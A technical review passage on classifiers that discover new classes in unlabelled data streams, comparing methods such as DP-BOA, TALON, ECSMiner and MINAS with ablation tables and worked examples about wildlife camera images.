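*DP-BOA* reports the best overall accuracy among the methods it compares on eight of ten datasets. On CUB, its method reached 53.4 per cent overall and 51.6 per cent on novel species, where the next best method, SynC, reached 40.9. It opened 75 classes for the 100 new species in CUB and 79 for the 98 new car models in Stanford Cars, so at least 25 species and 19 car models never got a class of their own. Including the known classes, it finished with 175 classes on CUB, which has 200, and 177 on Stanford Cars, which has 196. Although the total for Stanford Cars was close to the true number, the method sorted only 19.7 per cent of the novel images in that dataset correctly.

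SynC, with the help of CLIP features and text, scored higher overall than DP-BOA on ImageNet-100 (44.0 per cent against 33.8) and Oxford Pets (61.6 against 59.0). Even PHE matched DP-BOA on ImageNet-100. DP-BOA also lost accuracy on known classes in several datasets. It scored 53.4 per cent on known arachnid classes, while DiffGRE scored 76.6. The comparison leaves out AGE, TALON and PACO, which all scored higher than DP-BOA on Stanford Cars and lower on CUB.

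The next table gives overall accuracy when one part of the method changes. Animalia is a set of animal photographs with 77 classes.

| Version | Animalia | CUB | Oxford Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.7% | 53.4% | 59.0% |
| Spherical classes instead of ellipsoids | 41.7% | 40.4% | 47.1% |
| Expected covariance not taken from known classes | 47.9% | 40.8% | 56.0% |
| κ₀ fixed at 1 | 45.2% | 52.2% | 57.5% |
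| No prior on class size | 48.0% | 52.3% | 57.1% |
| Tuned probability threshold instead of a new-class hypothesis | 48.6% | 50.8% | 57.8% |
| Distance limit with one covariance for all classes | 44.4% | 36.8% | 45.2% |

The shape of the classes matters most. Suppose a class has a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another. An input 3 units from the mean is 1.5 standard deviations out along the first direction but 6 along the second, and a classifier that models the class as a sphere treats the two cases alike.

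The Chinese restaurant prior contributes much less. Removing it gives every hypothesis equal weight, which makes a new class billions of times more probable beforehand, yet accuracy falls by only 1 to 3 points, with a standard deviation between runs of 1.4 to 2.2 points. The explicit new-class hypothesis also adds little. A tuned threshold on the probabilities of the existing classes comes within 1.2 to 2.6 points of the full method, so most of the gain over a plain distance limit comes from modelling each class's shape and uncertainty. The Bayesian rule does have a practical advantage, because it uses one α everywhere, whereas the threshold had to be tuned on held-out data.

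The prior strength, n₀, is harder to set because the better value differs between datasets. On CUB, accuracy was 55.4 per cent with n₀ = 5 and 39.9 per cent with n₀ = 50, but on Animalia it was 40.7 per cent with n₀ = 5 and 51.4 per cent with n₀ = 25. Without the cap of 50, the method scored 92.8 per cent on the known classes of ImageNet-100 and 3.2 per cent on the novel ones. Freezing the class descriptions during the stream reduced accuracy on novel bird classes more than any change to the prior did. Better features helped as much as a better decision rule. With the same rule, adding a contrastive loss in training raised accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 33.8 to 47.1 per cent.

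*DP-BOA* also reports that false openings stayed below 1.3 per cent of the Animalia images in every fifth of the stream and ended at 0.5 per cent. The method finished with 81 classes, 39 of them known from the start, so it opened about 42 in a stream of some 5,100 images. Even if all of these openings had been false, the average rate would have been only 0.8 per cent, so the share of openings that were false would be more informative.

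### Why the model can miscount classes

A Dirichlet-process mixture can get the number of classes wrong even with unlimited data. In *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, Miller and Harrison (2013) discuss Huelsenbeck and Andolfatto's use of such a mixture to infer the number of populations from genetic data on 216 impalas of two subspecies. Miller and Harrison prove that when data come from a fixed, finite number of classes, the probability the model gives to the true number does not converge to 1 as the data grow. The result holds for normal distributions and many others, with α fixed. In their simulation with four real classes, the model often added a few tiny extra ones.

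This happens because of how the prior treats small classes. The Chinese restaurant process gives a grouping with K classes a probability proportional to α^K times the product of (n_k − 1)! over those classes. Splitting one input off a class of n members multiplies this probability by α/(n − 1). Any of the n inputs could be the one split off, so the resulting groupings together have about α times the probability of the unsplit one, however large n is.

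The inputs don't rule out the extra class either. Most members of a class fit it better than they would fit a new one, but a few in the tails fit a new class much better. In the one-dimensional example, the ratio of the new-class density to the known-class density averages exactly 1 over inputs from the known class, so the odds of one superfluous single-member class stay near α. The extra class therefore remains a serious possibility at α = 1. Lowering α to 10⁻⁹ makes that possibility negligible but also makes the boundary much wider.

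Miller and Harrison regard this as a misuse of the model rather than a defect, because the model still estimates the overall distribution of the data very well. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) extends the theorem to further models. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) adds that the theorem doesn't determine whether the estimated number of components settles on a wrong value or keeps growing, and cites a later proof that it diverges under certain priors.

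A model with a prior directly on a finite number of classes converges to the right number if its assumptions about the shape of the classes are correct. Miller and Harrison expect real data to violate those assumptions. If photographs of one species form two clumps, one of standing animals and one of lying animals, a model that represents each class as a single ellipsoid fits them better with two classes, and a small α will not prevent the split when the clumps lie far apart.

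### Early decisions that cannot be undone

A full Bayesian solution would consider every way of grouping all the inputs so far. Ten inputs can be grouped in 115,975 ways, as Sanborn and colleagues note, so any practical method must approximate. Anderson's algorithm and DP-BOA both assign each input to the most probable class when it arrives and never reconsider the assignment.

Suppose an aardvark arrives at 3.5 in the one-dimensional example with α = 1. The odds favour the known class by about 2.3 to 1, so the aardvark joins it. Later aardvarks then open a new class, which soon has ten members with a mean of 5 and a variance of 1. The odds would now favour the new class by about 15 to 1 for the first aardvark, but the system has already counted it in the known class. If the method also updates the known class's mean and variance, this mistake makes another slightly more likely.

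The order of inputs therefore affects the result, even though the underlying model does not depend on order. According to Sanborn and colleagues, Anderson's algorithm always grouped the objects in one experiment one way when they came in the first order and a different way when they came in the second. *DP-BOA* tested bursts of up to ten images from the same class. In that test, accuracy fell from 53.4 to 50.5 per cent on CUB but rose from 32.4 to 35.0 per cent on Stanford Cars.

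A particle filter reduces the damage by keeping several groupings, called particles, at once. Each new input extends them in different ways, and those that predict the inputs well gain weight while others are dropped. In a small example, Sanborn and colleagues found that 100 particles came very close to the exact probabilities. Dundar and colleagues used 2,000 on images of bacterial colonies from 28 strains, four of which they had removed from the training set. They set α to 10 to reflect a prior belief that 95 per cent of samples came from known strains. The filter found all four hidden strains and split each into 1.2 to 2.0 classes on average, compared with 1.7 to 5.5 for an earlier method. Accuracy on the known strains was almost the same, at 91.1 and 91.2 per cent. The earlier method also lacked a prior over classes, which may explain part of the improvement.

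Particles need a lot of memory when feature vectors are large. DP-BOA's class statistics take up about 620 megabytes on CUB, so ten groupings with separate statistics would need about 6 gigabytes. A low-rank version of the method needs only 51 megabytes, which would make it more practical to keep several groupings, but it loses 1.2 points of accuracy.

### The missing noise hypothesis

DP-BOA compares only the existing classes and a new one, so it must assign a corrupted reading to one of them. In the one-dimensional example, a glitch at 25 has a density of only about 0.0018 under a new class, but its density under the known class is more than 100 orders of magnitude smaller, so the glitch almost certainly opens a new class. The further an outlier lies from the known classes, the higher the probability that DP-BOA assigns to a new class.

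A background component would add noise as a third hypothesis. Suppose that 1 per cent of readings are noise, spread evenly between −50 and 50, so that the noise density is 0.01 everywhere in that range. After 100 readings from the known class, and with α = 1, the system compares three products:

- known class: 0.99 × (100/101) × N(x; 0, 1)
- new class: 0.99 × (1/101) × N(x; 0, 101)
- noise: 0.01 × 0.01

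Readings within 3.74 of zero still join the known class. Those between 3.74 and about 16.6 from zero open a new class, and the classifier discards those further out, including the glitch at 25. The extra hypothesis therefore limits how far from zero the first member of a new class can be.

This limit tightens as the stream gets longer, because the prior chance of a new class falls as 1/(N + 1) while the share of noise stays at 1 per cent. After about 400 readings, noise is the better explanation for every reading outside the known class, so no single reading can open a new one. The classifier would then dismiss even a real new species on its first appearance. Whether it should do so depends on how common new species are compared with faults, which cannot be estimated from one reading.

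The noise density is also hard to choose for learned features. Doubling the assumed range of each of 768 features divides a uniform density by 2⁷⁶⁸, enough to reverse almost any comparison. A noise density fitted to real corrupted frames would be more credible. Dundar and colleagues cite a 2003 mixture model by Miller and Browning that combined class discovery with outlier rejection, but consider it impractical for long streams.

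Even a well-chosen background handles only isolated noise. Fifty frames from the same fogged lens may have very similar feature vectors, so a compact new class would predict them far better than a diffuse background. The system would need labelled examples of fog, or some other information about the camera, to learn that this class is not an animal.

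## Building a class from a single example

When a system opens a class, it usually has only one feature vector to describe it. That vector gives the class a location but doesn't show how far other members may lie from it, or in which directions. For example, a hartebeest's features may change a lot with its distance from the camera and very little with the time of day, or the reverse, and one photograph isn't enough to tell which.

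A single example can't show how varied its class is, so the classifier needs another basis for setting the spread. Using Fuzzy ART's vigilance parameter or a cosine threshold means assuming that a new class is about as varied as the rest.

### Borrowing the spread of similar classes

Salakhutdinov, Tenenbaum and Torralba (2010) proposed a more selective method in *One-Shot Learning with a Hierarchical Nonparametric Bayesian Model*. They note that someone who sees a wildebeest for the first time can draw on experience of horses, cows and sheep, which look alike and vary in similar ways. Their model sorts the known classes into super-categories, such as animals and vehicles, and learns a typical mean and spread for each. It infers these groups from the classes, without group labels.

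Given one example of a new class, the model finds the super-category that best explains it, or creates another if none fits. For each feature, let m be the super-category's mean and τ its typical precision, which is one divided by the variance. The number α measures how closely the precisions of its classes cluster around τ, and ν sets how strongly m pulls on the mean of a new class. After one example with the value x, the estimates for the new class are

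mean = (νm + x) / (ν + 1)

expected precision = (α + ½) / (α/τ + ν(x − m)² / (2(ν + 1)))

Salakhutdinov and colleagues set ν to 0.1, so the estimated mean lies ten-elevenths of the way from m to x and depends almost entirely on the example. The spread still comes almost entirely from the super-category. With τ = 1 and α = 10, an example 3 units from m gives an expected precision of 1.01. An example 10 units away lowers it only to 0.72, which widens the standard deviation from 1 to about 1.2.

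They tested the model on handwritten digits and on photographs from 24 categories of objects and scenes. They hid each class in turn, supplied one or more examples of it, and ranked test images by how likely they were to belong to that class. The table gives the chance that a random member of the class ranks above a random non-member, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Source of the spread | Digits, 1 example | Digits, 20 examples | Photographs, 1 example | Photographs, 20 examples |
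|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every feature | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| The new class's own examples | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| All known classes together | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| The most similar known classes | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| The correct spread, supplied by the researchers | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

With one example, borrowing the spread from similar classes closed most of the gap to the correct spread, while borrowing it from all classes hardly helped. By 20 examples, the source no longer mattered, as long as the method learned a spread.

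Borrowing from the wrong classes gave worse results than weighting every feature equally, as when the researchers gave the digit nine the spread of the digit two, or gave cows the spread of forks. Borrowing from the right classes is also risky, because those classes are the easiest to confuse with the new one. In one test, a search based on a single picture of a cow returned many pictures of sheep.

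*DP-BOA* uses the average covariance of all known classes, as in the third row of the table. The table's experiments used raw pixels and hand-designed texture features, but the average can help more with learned features, as its benefit to DP-BOA on CUB suggests.

### Classes wider or narrower than expected

Suppose each input is one number, the borrowed standard deviation is 1, and the system accepts an input into a new class if it lies within 3 units of the first example. If the borrowed value is correct, the system accepts about 97 per cent of later members. If the true standard deviation is 2, it accepts only 71 per cent, and the rest are likely to open duplicate classes.

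If the true standard deviation is 0.5, nearly every member passes, but the class extends 3 units, or six standard deviations, on each side. When the first example lies at the class mean and another narrow species is centred 3 units away, about half of that species falls inside the class. A class that is wider than expected therefore tends to split, and a narrower one tends to absorb its neighbours.

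Such mismatches are common. *DP-BOA* measured the spread of CUB species in its learned features and found that it varies substantially, with many species stretched out in some directions. Its method corrects the borrowed spread as the new class gains members. On CUB, the borrowed value carries about as much weight as seven examples. If the true variance is four times the borrowed one, the estimate reaches between two and three times the borrowed value after seven members and more than three times after thirty.

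That calculation assumes the class receives a representative sample of its members. A class that starts too narrow rejects its outlying members, so the members it keeps make it look narrower than it is.

### Storing, imprinting or retraining

The simplest way to install a class is to store the first feature vector as its prototype, as Wu and colleagues do in TALON. A neural network with an output layer offers a second way. Its output layer holds one weight vector per class, and *Low-Shot Learning with Imprinted Weights* (2017) proposes copying the feature vector of the new example straight into that layer:

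w_new = f(x)

This method, called weight imprinting, scales the features and the weights to length 1, so the class with the highest output is the one whose weight vector has the highest cosine similarity to the input. *Online Refinement of a Scene Recognition Model for Mobile Robots* (2022) describes the weights as templates for this reason. Imprinting therefore gives the same result as storing a prototype, but the new weights can still be fine-tuned later.

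Imprinting averages the features of a class's examples. If there is only one example, it can average the features of randomly altered copies, such as different crops. This makes the template depend less on how the photographer framed the animal, but cropping doesn't remove blur from the photograph.

The third way is to train the network on the new example. Under the usual training loss, each step on an image with features f changes the output weights as follows, where r is the learning rate and p_c is the probability the network gives to class c:

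w_new ← w_new + r(1 − p_new)f

w_c ← w_c − r p_c f, for every old class c

Suppose the new class is the hartebeest and the network gives its first image a high probability of being a wildebeest. Training then pushes the wildebeest weights away from that image's features more than it pushes the weights of any other old class. If the training batch has no wildebeest images, nothing pushes them back. Training the earlier layers too changes the features of every class, so any stored prototypes no longer match them.

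Carpenter and colleagues gave a related explanation in 1991. Backpropagation, the standard training method, reduces the difference between a network's actual and desired output. Learning a new example in one step means reducing that difference to zero immediately, which overwrites earlier learning indiscriminately. Backpropagation networks therefore need slow training on a mixture of old and new examples, but there may be only one image of a rare animal to learn from.

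Storing or imprinting a template for a new class leaves the old weights unchanged, but the classifier can still start mislabeling inputs from the old classes. If the hartebeest template is close to the wildebeest template, some wildebeest images will be classified as hartebeest.

### What retraining costs in practice

Few-shot class-incremental learning studies this problem with labelled examples. In the usual test on CUB, a network first learns 100 species from 30 images each, then learns ten more species in each of ten sessions, typically from five images per species. Ahmad, Dhamija and colleagues compared methods on this test in *Variable Few Shot Class Incremental and Open World Learning* (2022). The accuracy of TOPIC, from the researchers who introduced the task, fell from 68.7 to 26.3 per cent over the ten sessions. The accuracy of CEC, which updates the classifier but not the features,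 fell from 75.9 to 52.3 per cent. Some of each decline would occur even without forgetting, because the number of species to distinguish doubles.

Ahmad and colleagues' own method keeps two feature networks frozen and trains only a small classifier on top. To protect the old classes, it stores one mean feature vector for each and includes these vectors in later training. Its final accuracy was 53.0 per cent. In a variant of the test with varying numbers of species and images, updating one of the feature networks in every session raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.3 points.

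Recent methods for unlabelled streams differ on whether they freeze the features. *DP-BOA* freezes them so that any gain in accuracy comes mainly from its decision rule. It discusses updating them during the stream as a possible extension, but warns that this risks drift or forgetting. It also warns that training a network to be more confident may push novel inputs into existing classes. TALON updates its feature network after every batch of 64 images. Its training objective rewards confident predictions, but also includes terms meant to keep features close to their prototypes and classes apart.

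The next table shows how TALON's two kinds of update affect accuracy. All four versions use the angular margin in training.

| Version | CUB, all | CUB, known | CUB, novel | Stanford Cars, all | Stanford Cars, known | Stanford Cars, novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 45.7% | 58.6% | 39.2% | 49.0% | 65.4% | 41.4% |
| Prototypes only | 46.7% | 57.7% | 41.2% | 52.7% | 69.7% | 44.5% |
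| Feature network only | 46.7% | 57.8% | 41.1% | 52.1% | 71.1% | 42.9% |
| Both | 45.5% | 60.7% | 37.8% | 53.5% | 74.2% | 43.6% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the full method is best on both datasets, but on CUB it scored slightly below the version with no updates. Differences of about one point on CUB are no larger than the variation *DP-BOA* reports between its own runs on that dataset. The gains on Stanford Cars are clearer.

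When TALON made both updates, accuracy on known classes rose on both datasets, while accuracy on novel birds fell. This pattern fits DP-BOA's warning better than it fits forgetting. TENT, an earlier method that trains only for confidence, lowered overall accuracy from 49.0 to 48.1 per cent on Stanford Cars and from 61.7 to 58.4 per cent on Oxford Pets. These streams contain only a few thousand images, so they can't show how months of updates would affect a camera's first ten classes.

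### Updating after the first example

A new class needs to change quickly at first because its only example may be unusual, but once established it should change slowly so that a few bad inputs can't spoil it. Fuzzy ART's fast-commit slow-recode option sets the learning rate β to 1 when an unused class takes its first input, so the class records that input completely. It then sets β below 1 for later inputs. Carpenter and colleagues wanted a network to learn rare events at once without letting noise erase what it had already learned.

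Suppose a class starts at a body size of 0.2 and β then drops to 0.1. A reading of 0.4 stretches the box only to 0.22. If that reading repeats, the edge reaches 0.33 after ten presentations and 0.38 after about twenty. A single glitch therefore has little effect, but the box still adapts to a persistent change. The option doesn't protect against a bad first example, because the class records its first example at full strength and boxes never shrink to exclude it.

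DP-BOA uses a running average instead. The n-th member moves the class mean by 1/n of its distance from the old mean, so the first example has half the weight after two members and a thirtieth after thirty. The method also updates the spread and the member count.

These updates can greatly improve accuracy on novel classes. When *DP-BOA* froze the class descriptions during the stream, accuracy on novel classes fell from 51.6 to 27.0 per cent on CUB and from 43.7 to 30.5 per cent on Animalia. Accuracy on known classes, which start with many labelled images, fell by only about 4 points on each dataset. The pattern reversed on Oxford Pets, where accuracy fell by 2.4 points on novel classes and 7.8 points on known ones.

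TALON moves each prototype μ towards the average of the inputs assigned to it in the latest batch. The size of the step is

step = η × confidence × n / (n + κ)

where n is the number of those inputs and confidence is their average similarity to the prototype. For known classes η is 0.06 and κ is 32, and for new ones η is 0.3 and κ is 8. With two inputs at an average similarity of 0.8, a new prototype moves 4.8 per cent of the way and a known one 0.3 per cent.

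Even the faster rate is slow for a rare species. A novel species in the CUB stream has about 30 images, and a batch of 64 seldom contains more than one of them. At a similarity of 0.8, each later image moves the prototype by 2.7 per cent. After 29 later images, the first image still makes up nearly half of the prototype, compared with a thirtieth in a running average. This may help explain why updating prototypes raised TALON's score on novel classes by only 2 to 3 points, although DP-BOA's ablation also froze the spread, which TALON doesn't model.

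### One blurred frame

Suppose a classifier opens a new class when an image's cosine similarity to every existing prototype is below 0.7. A blurred camera photo of a running hyena has a similarity of 0.62 to the hyena prototype and less to the others, so the classifier opens a spurious class. What happens to that class depends on whether later photos have similar blur.

If nothing similar arrives, the spurious class keeps its single member and does little harm, because sharp photographs of hyenas still match the hyena prototype better. But if the next hyena photograph is slightly blurred, it might have a similarity of 0.72 to the hyena prototype and 0.78 to the spurious one. It then joins the spurious class, although the system would have labelled it correctly if that class did not exist. A blurred buffalo with a similarity of 0.60 to its own class and 0.74 to the spurious one joins as well,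 and the class now holds two species that share only the blur.

The update rule determines how the class changes as it gains examples. Under a running average, adding the slightly blurred hyena raises the similarity between the spurious prototype and the hyena prototype from 0.62 to 0.71. The spurious class will then probably capture more real hyenas and become a duplicate hyena class. Under TALON's rule, the similarity rises only to 0.63, so the prototype stays near the blur and the class keeps collecting blurred animals of any species.

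Wu and colleagues argue that their rule limits the damage from an early outlier, because a class without supporting inputs receives negligible updates. This does stop the prototype from drifting, but the size of the updates doesn't affect which inputs the class can accept. The decision rule compares only similarities, so it treats a prototype with one member the same as one with hundreds. TALON also has no step for deleting a single-member prototype.

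A blurred first frame can also damage a class that ought to exist. If the first aardvark image is blurred and later sharp images fall below the threshold, the first sharp one opens a second class for the same species. Each new aardvark image then goes to whichever class is closer. A running average could pull the two prototypes together, but none of these rules would merge the classes.

Such false openings can be frequent. On Animalia, *DP-BOA* counted how often each method opened a new class for an image whose real class already had one. The hash-based method PHE did so for 8.9 per cent of images in the first fifth of the stream (about 90 images) and 4.4 per cent in the last fifth. A class opened by mistake early on can capture inputs for the rest of the stream.

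### With and without a label

If the first example is labelled, its blur no longer determines which later images belong to its class, although the image is still not typical of its species. If an ecologist labels the blurred frame "hyena", the system adds it to the right class. If the label is "aardvark", it confirms that the new class is real, and a second image with that label will join the class however different the two images look.

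Without a label, an image can open a new class only if it lies far enough from the known classes, so the first example is not a random member of its class. In the earlier one-dimensional case, the known class is centred on 0 and inputs beyond 3.74 open a new class. If a new species has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, only about 23 per cent of its members lie beyond that boundary. The first example lies at 4.3 on average, more than one standard deviation above the species' true mean. New species that most resemble known ones therefore tend to have the least typical first examples.

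The same selection can waste labels. In the open-world test of Ahmad and colleagues, a person labels only images that the system has flagged as unknown. With a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of images from the original species, their method flagged 46 per cent of the training images of new species and never learned from the rest. Average accuracy was 57.2 per cent, compared with 61.3 per cent when every new image came with a label. With a stricter threshold, the method flagged 61 per cent of the new images, but accuracy fell to 54.9 per cent because it also rejected more images of species it had already learned.

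Salakhutdinov and colleagues also tried their model without labels for the new classes. They trained it on 21 of the 24 photograph categories, leaving out clouds, trees and chimneys, and then showed it one unlabelled image of each. The model gave the cloud a 0.87 probability of belonging to a new class. It gave the tree only 0.28 and classified it as an odd example of "countryside", and it gave the chimney 0.42 and classified it as a building. When they supplied three unlabelled images of each, along with nine from familiar categories, and let the model regroup all 18, it formed three new classes with the right three images in each.

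## Waiting for more examples before opening a class

Salakhutdinov and colleagues' model grouped trees and chimneys incorrectly when it had one image of each, but correctly when it had three. Methods for data streams wait for more examples as their main defence against noise. They hold unmatched inputs in a temporary buffer and open a class only when enough of those inputs resemble one another. A class opened this way also starts with several examples, which give it a mean and some indication of its spread.

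### Why scattered errors rarely form a group

The earlier test, with a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, flagged 90 of 100 novel inputs but also 198 known ones. Suppose the 198 false alarms are scattered evenly and independently over the feature space, and the neighbourhood of an input covers 1 per cent of that space. Each false alarm would then have on average about 2 others in its neighbourhood (197 × 0.01). If opening a class requires an outlier with at least nine neighbours, each false alarm has about a 0.0002 chance of qualifying, and the expected number that qualify is about 0.04. But if the 90 novel inputs all show aardvarks and look alike, each has dozens of neighbours.

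This protection depends heavily on the quota, and also on how long the buffer keeps inputs. If four neighbours were enough, about 27 of the false alarms would qualify. If the stream ran twice as long and the buffer kept all 396 false alarms, each would have about four neighbours on average, and about eight would have nine or more. A buffer therefore has to discard old inputs, or groups will eventually form by chance.

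Real false alarms are rarely scattered so evenly, because many are unusual members of known classes and lie just outside the class boundaries. If they occupy only a tenth of the space, a neighbourhood of the same size holds about 20 of them. False alarms are also not independent when they share a cause. If a dirty lens accounts for 30 of the 198 frames and the smear gives them similar feature vectors, each frame has the other 29 as neighbours, and the system opens a class for the smear. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the lens keeps producing matching frames.

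### OLINDDA and a single normal class

OLINDDA (Spinosa, Carvalho and Gama, 2007) is an early method with such a buffer. It starts with one "normal" class, which it describes with spherical clusters. An input inside a sphere counts as normal, and any other input goes into a memory of unknowns. OLINDDA then looks for clusters in that memory. Spinosa and colleagues (2009) require a candidate cluster to be representative (have enough members) and cohesive (have members close together). A cluster that passes both tests becomes either an extension of the normal class or a new concept.

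A cluster counts as cohesive only if it is at least as dense as the normal class. If photographs of aardvarks vary more than photographs of the animals the system already has classes for, they will never form a cohesive cluster, no matter how many arrive.

### ECSMiner and its time limits

ECSMiner drops the density requirement and allows any number of known classes. Masud, Gao and colleagues (2009), in *Classification and Novel Class Detection in Concept-Drifting Data Streams under Time Constraints*, describe these steps:

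1. The method divides the stream into chunks of 2,000 inputs. When all the inputs in a chunk have labels, it trains a classifier on them, and it keeps the six most accurate classifiers.
2. It summarises each classifier's training data as about 50 spheres, each reaching from the centre of a cluster to its furthest member. It discards clusters with fewer than three members as noise.
3. An input inside any sphere gets a label at once, by a vote of the classifiers. An input outside every sphere of every classifier goes into the buffer.
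4. When the buffer holds more than q inputs, the method checks whether they form a group. It repeats the check at most once every q arrivals.

The check compares an outlier's distance to other outliers with its distance to the known classes. For an outlier x, let D_out(x) be the mean distance to its q nearest neighbours in the buffer. Let D_known(x) be the mean distance to the q nearest members of a known class, using the class for which this is smallest. The score is

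q-NSC(x) = (D_known(x) − D_out(x)) / max(D_known(x), D_out(x))

The score lies between −1 and 1, and a positive value means that x is closer to other outliers than to any known class. If an aardvark's mean distance is 2 from other outliers and 5 from the nearest known class, its score is (5 − 2)/5 = 0.6. If a blurred hyena's mean distance is 6 from other outliers and 4 from the hyena class, its score is (4 − 6)/6, or about −0.33. ECSMiner reports a novel class when more than q outliers have positive scores according to all six classifiers. Masud and colleagues set q to 50. To save time, they score small clusters of outliers instead of individual inputs.

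T_l is the number of arrivals before an input's true label becomes available, and T_c is the most arrivals the method may wait before classifying the input. T_c must be shorter than T_l, because otherwise the system could wait for the label. In one set of tests, T_l was 1,000 and T_c was 400. If ECSMiner finds no novel class within T_c arrivals of an outlier, it assigns the outlier to a known class. The outlier can stay in the buffer as evidence until it is 2,000 arrivals old, unless its label turns out to be a known class or an updated classifier covers it.

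### How many novel inputs ECSMiner missed

Masud and colleagues measured the share of novel inputs that each method assigned to known classes, the share of known inputs it labeled novel, and the share of all inputs it misclassified. For comparison, they ran one OLINDDA model per known class, labeled an input novel if every model rejected it, and used a separate classifier for the rest. The table shows the percentages they obtained with decision trees.

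| Stream | Novel missed, ECSMiner | Novel missed, OLINDDA | Known called novel, ECSMiner | Known called novel, OLINDDA | All errors, ECSMiner | All errors, OLINDDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 20 classes | 0.0 | 26.5 | 0.02 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 8.9 |
| Network intrusions | 1.0 | 13.2 | 0.9 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 5.8 |
| Forest cover types | 0.2 | 30.7 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Synthetic, drift but no new classes | – | – | 0.0 | 2.4 | 6.9 | 14.1 |

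ECSMiner missed far fewer novel inputs than OLINDDA, but on forest cover it called known inputs novel almost three times as often. About 12 per cent of the first 100,000 inputs in that stream were novel. If only 1 per cent were novel and the error rates stayed the same, about three in four of the inputs ECSMiner called novel would be known. Its miss rate also depends on the base classifier. With a nearest-neighbour classifier instead of decision trees, ECSMiner missed 8.4 per cent of the novel inputs on forest cover and 5.9 per cent on the network stream.

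These figures measure detection, which is easier than opening the right classes. When several new classes arrive together, ECSMiner labels them all "novel" and separates them only after their true labels arrive. In these tests every label arrived, with a delay of 1,000 inputs in the main comparison, but an unattended camera may never receive any. Oliveira, Paiva and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification*, call late labels the least addressed of the six data-stream problems they list.

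ECSMiner also forgets classes, because it removes the oldest classifier when that is the only one that has learned a certain class. If wildebeest leave the area for months and then return, ECSMiner treats them as novel again.

### MINAS and several new classes at once

MINAS, which Carvalho and Gama present as a multiclass method, needs no labels after its initial training. It represents each known class by a set of small clusters, 100 in the setting that worked best. For each cluster, it stores the number of members, their sum, the sum of their squares and the time of the latest arrival. From these it can calculate the cluster's centre and radius without keeping the inputs. A new input within the radius of the nearest cluster gets that cluster's label, and any other input goes into a short-term memory.

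When the memory holds enough inputs, MINAS clusters them. A valid cluster needs a minimum number of members and a positive value of

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where b is the distance from its centre to the nearest existing centre and a is the standard deviation of its members' distances from their own centre. MINAS then compares b with a threshold T. If b is at most T, the cluster extends the nearest class, so a gradual change in how hyenas look can widen the hyena class. If b is larger, the cluster becomes a new class with a number for a name.

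A classifier that waits for more examples still uses a similarity threshold, but applies it to the centre of a group, which varies less than a single input. If ten inputs vary independently, the standard deviation of their mean is about a third of that of a single input.

Setting T was still the method's main weakness. By default, T is 1.1 times the standard deviation of distances within the nearest existing cluster. On a synthetic stream with 20 classes, MINAS opened new classes correctly at first. After about 100,000 inputs, it still flagged inputs from new classes as unfamiliar, but then classified them as extensions of known classes. Two other ways of calculating T did not improve results overall.

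In tests without labels, a modified ECSMiner opened a new class almost every time it searched its buffer. MINAS opened fewer classes and had similar error on most streams. Much of this difference doesn't affect the error measure, which matches each opened class to the real class that supplies most of its members, so ten separate classes of hyenas would all count as correct. The measure also leaves out inputs still in the buffer, so a method can lower its error by leaving difficult inputs there.

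This test also fails on the dirty lens, because it can score smeared frames higher than images of a new species. Thirty smeared frames might have a = 0.2 and b = 5, which gives a score of 0.96. Aardvarks in many different poses might have a = 2 and the same b, which gives only 0.6.

### Delay, memory and rare species

A new class must appear often enough to meet the quota before the buffer discards its examples. If a fraction r of the stream belongs to the new class, the test catches a fraction d of those inputs, and the buffer keeps each one for W arrivals, then the buffer holds about r × d × W of them at a time. Suppose one frame in 1,000 shows an aardvark, the test catches 90 per cent of those frames, and the buffer keeps each one for 2,000 arrivals. The buffer then holds 1.8 aardvark frames on average, so it is very unlikely to meet even a quota of ten.

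ECSMiner requires more than 50 frames of the species in the buffer at once, so the species would have to make up nearly 3 per cent of the stream. For its first frame to be classified correctly within 400 arrivals, the species would have to make up about one frame in seven. Lowering the quota or keeping frames for longer would help with rare species, but either change would also cause more chance groups to be mistaken for new classes.

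Animals that arrive in groups reach the quota sooner. But ten frames of one blurred hyena can also fill a quota of ten in a few seconds. Counting only one frame per visit would prevent this, although rare species would then take even longer to qualify.

Masud and colleagues varied T_c and q on the forest cover dataset. A longer T_c reduced the share of novel inputs that ECSMiner missed, and values of q between 20 and 100 worked best. With a much larger q, ECSMiner missed classes that had too few members in a chunk.

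Memory is a smaller problem. A feature vector of 768 numbers takes about 3 kilobytes at ordinary precision, so 2,000 of them fit in about 6 megabytes. Searching the buffer can be a bigger problem than storing it. On the network stream, the OLINDDA comparison processed 33 inputs per second, while ECSMiner processed 888. OLINDDA was slower partly because it ran a separate model for each class and looked for clusters every time another unknown arrived.

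Waiting also conflicts with on-the-fly category discovery, which requires an answer as soon as each input arrives. One compromise is to answer "unknown" at first and fill in the class later. That would suit an annual count of species, but not a system that has to act on each input immediately.

### Merging, pruning and expiry

A system that cannot wait for more examples can open classes freely and correct them afterwards. Merge ART, for example, joins classes that match each other well. Other methods delete classes that look unreliable or are no longer used.

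*Towards Initialization-Agnostic Clustering with Iterative Adaptive Resonance Theory* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a step to Fuzzy ART that deletes unstable classes. The method, IR-ART, runs Fuzzy ART over the whole dataset twice. It treats any class that lost members between the two passes as unstable and deletes it. It then multiplies the vigilance of each surviving class by 0.99, so that they can take in the inputs left without a class, and runs another pass. The process stops when the assignments no longer change or after a set number of passes.

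Qu and colleagues tested IR-ART on 15 datasets with vigilance values from 0.05 to 0.95. They scored the results with the adjusted Rand index, which measures agreement with the true classes and is about 0 for random groupings and 1 for perfect ones. Averaged over all vigilance values, IR-ART scored higher than Fuzzy ART on 14 of the 15 datasets. On Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, the average score rose from 0.37 to 0.46. On a dataset of intertwined spirals, it fell from 0.05 to 0.04. Qu and colleagues suggest the method may delete too many classes in such cases.

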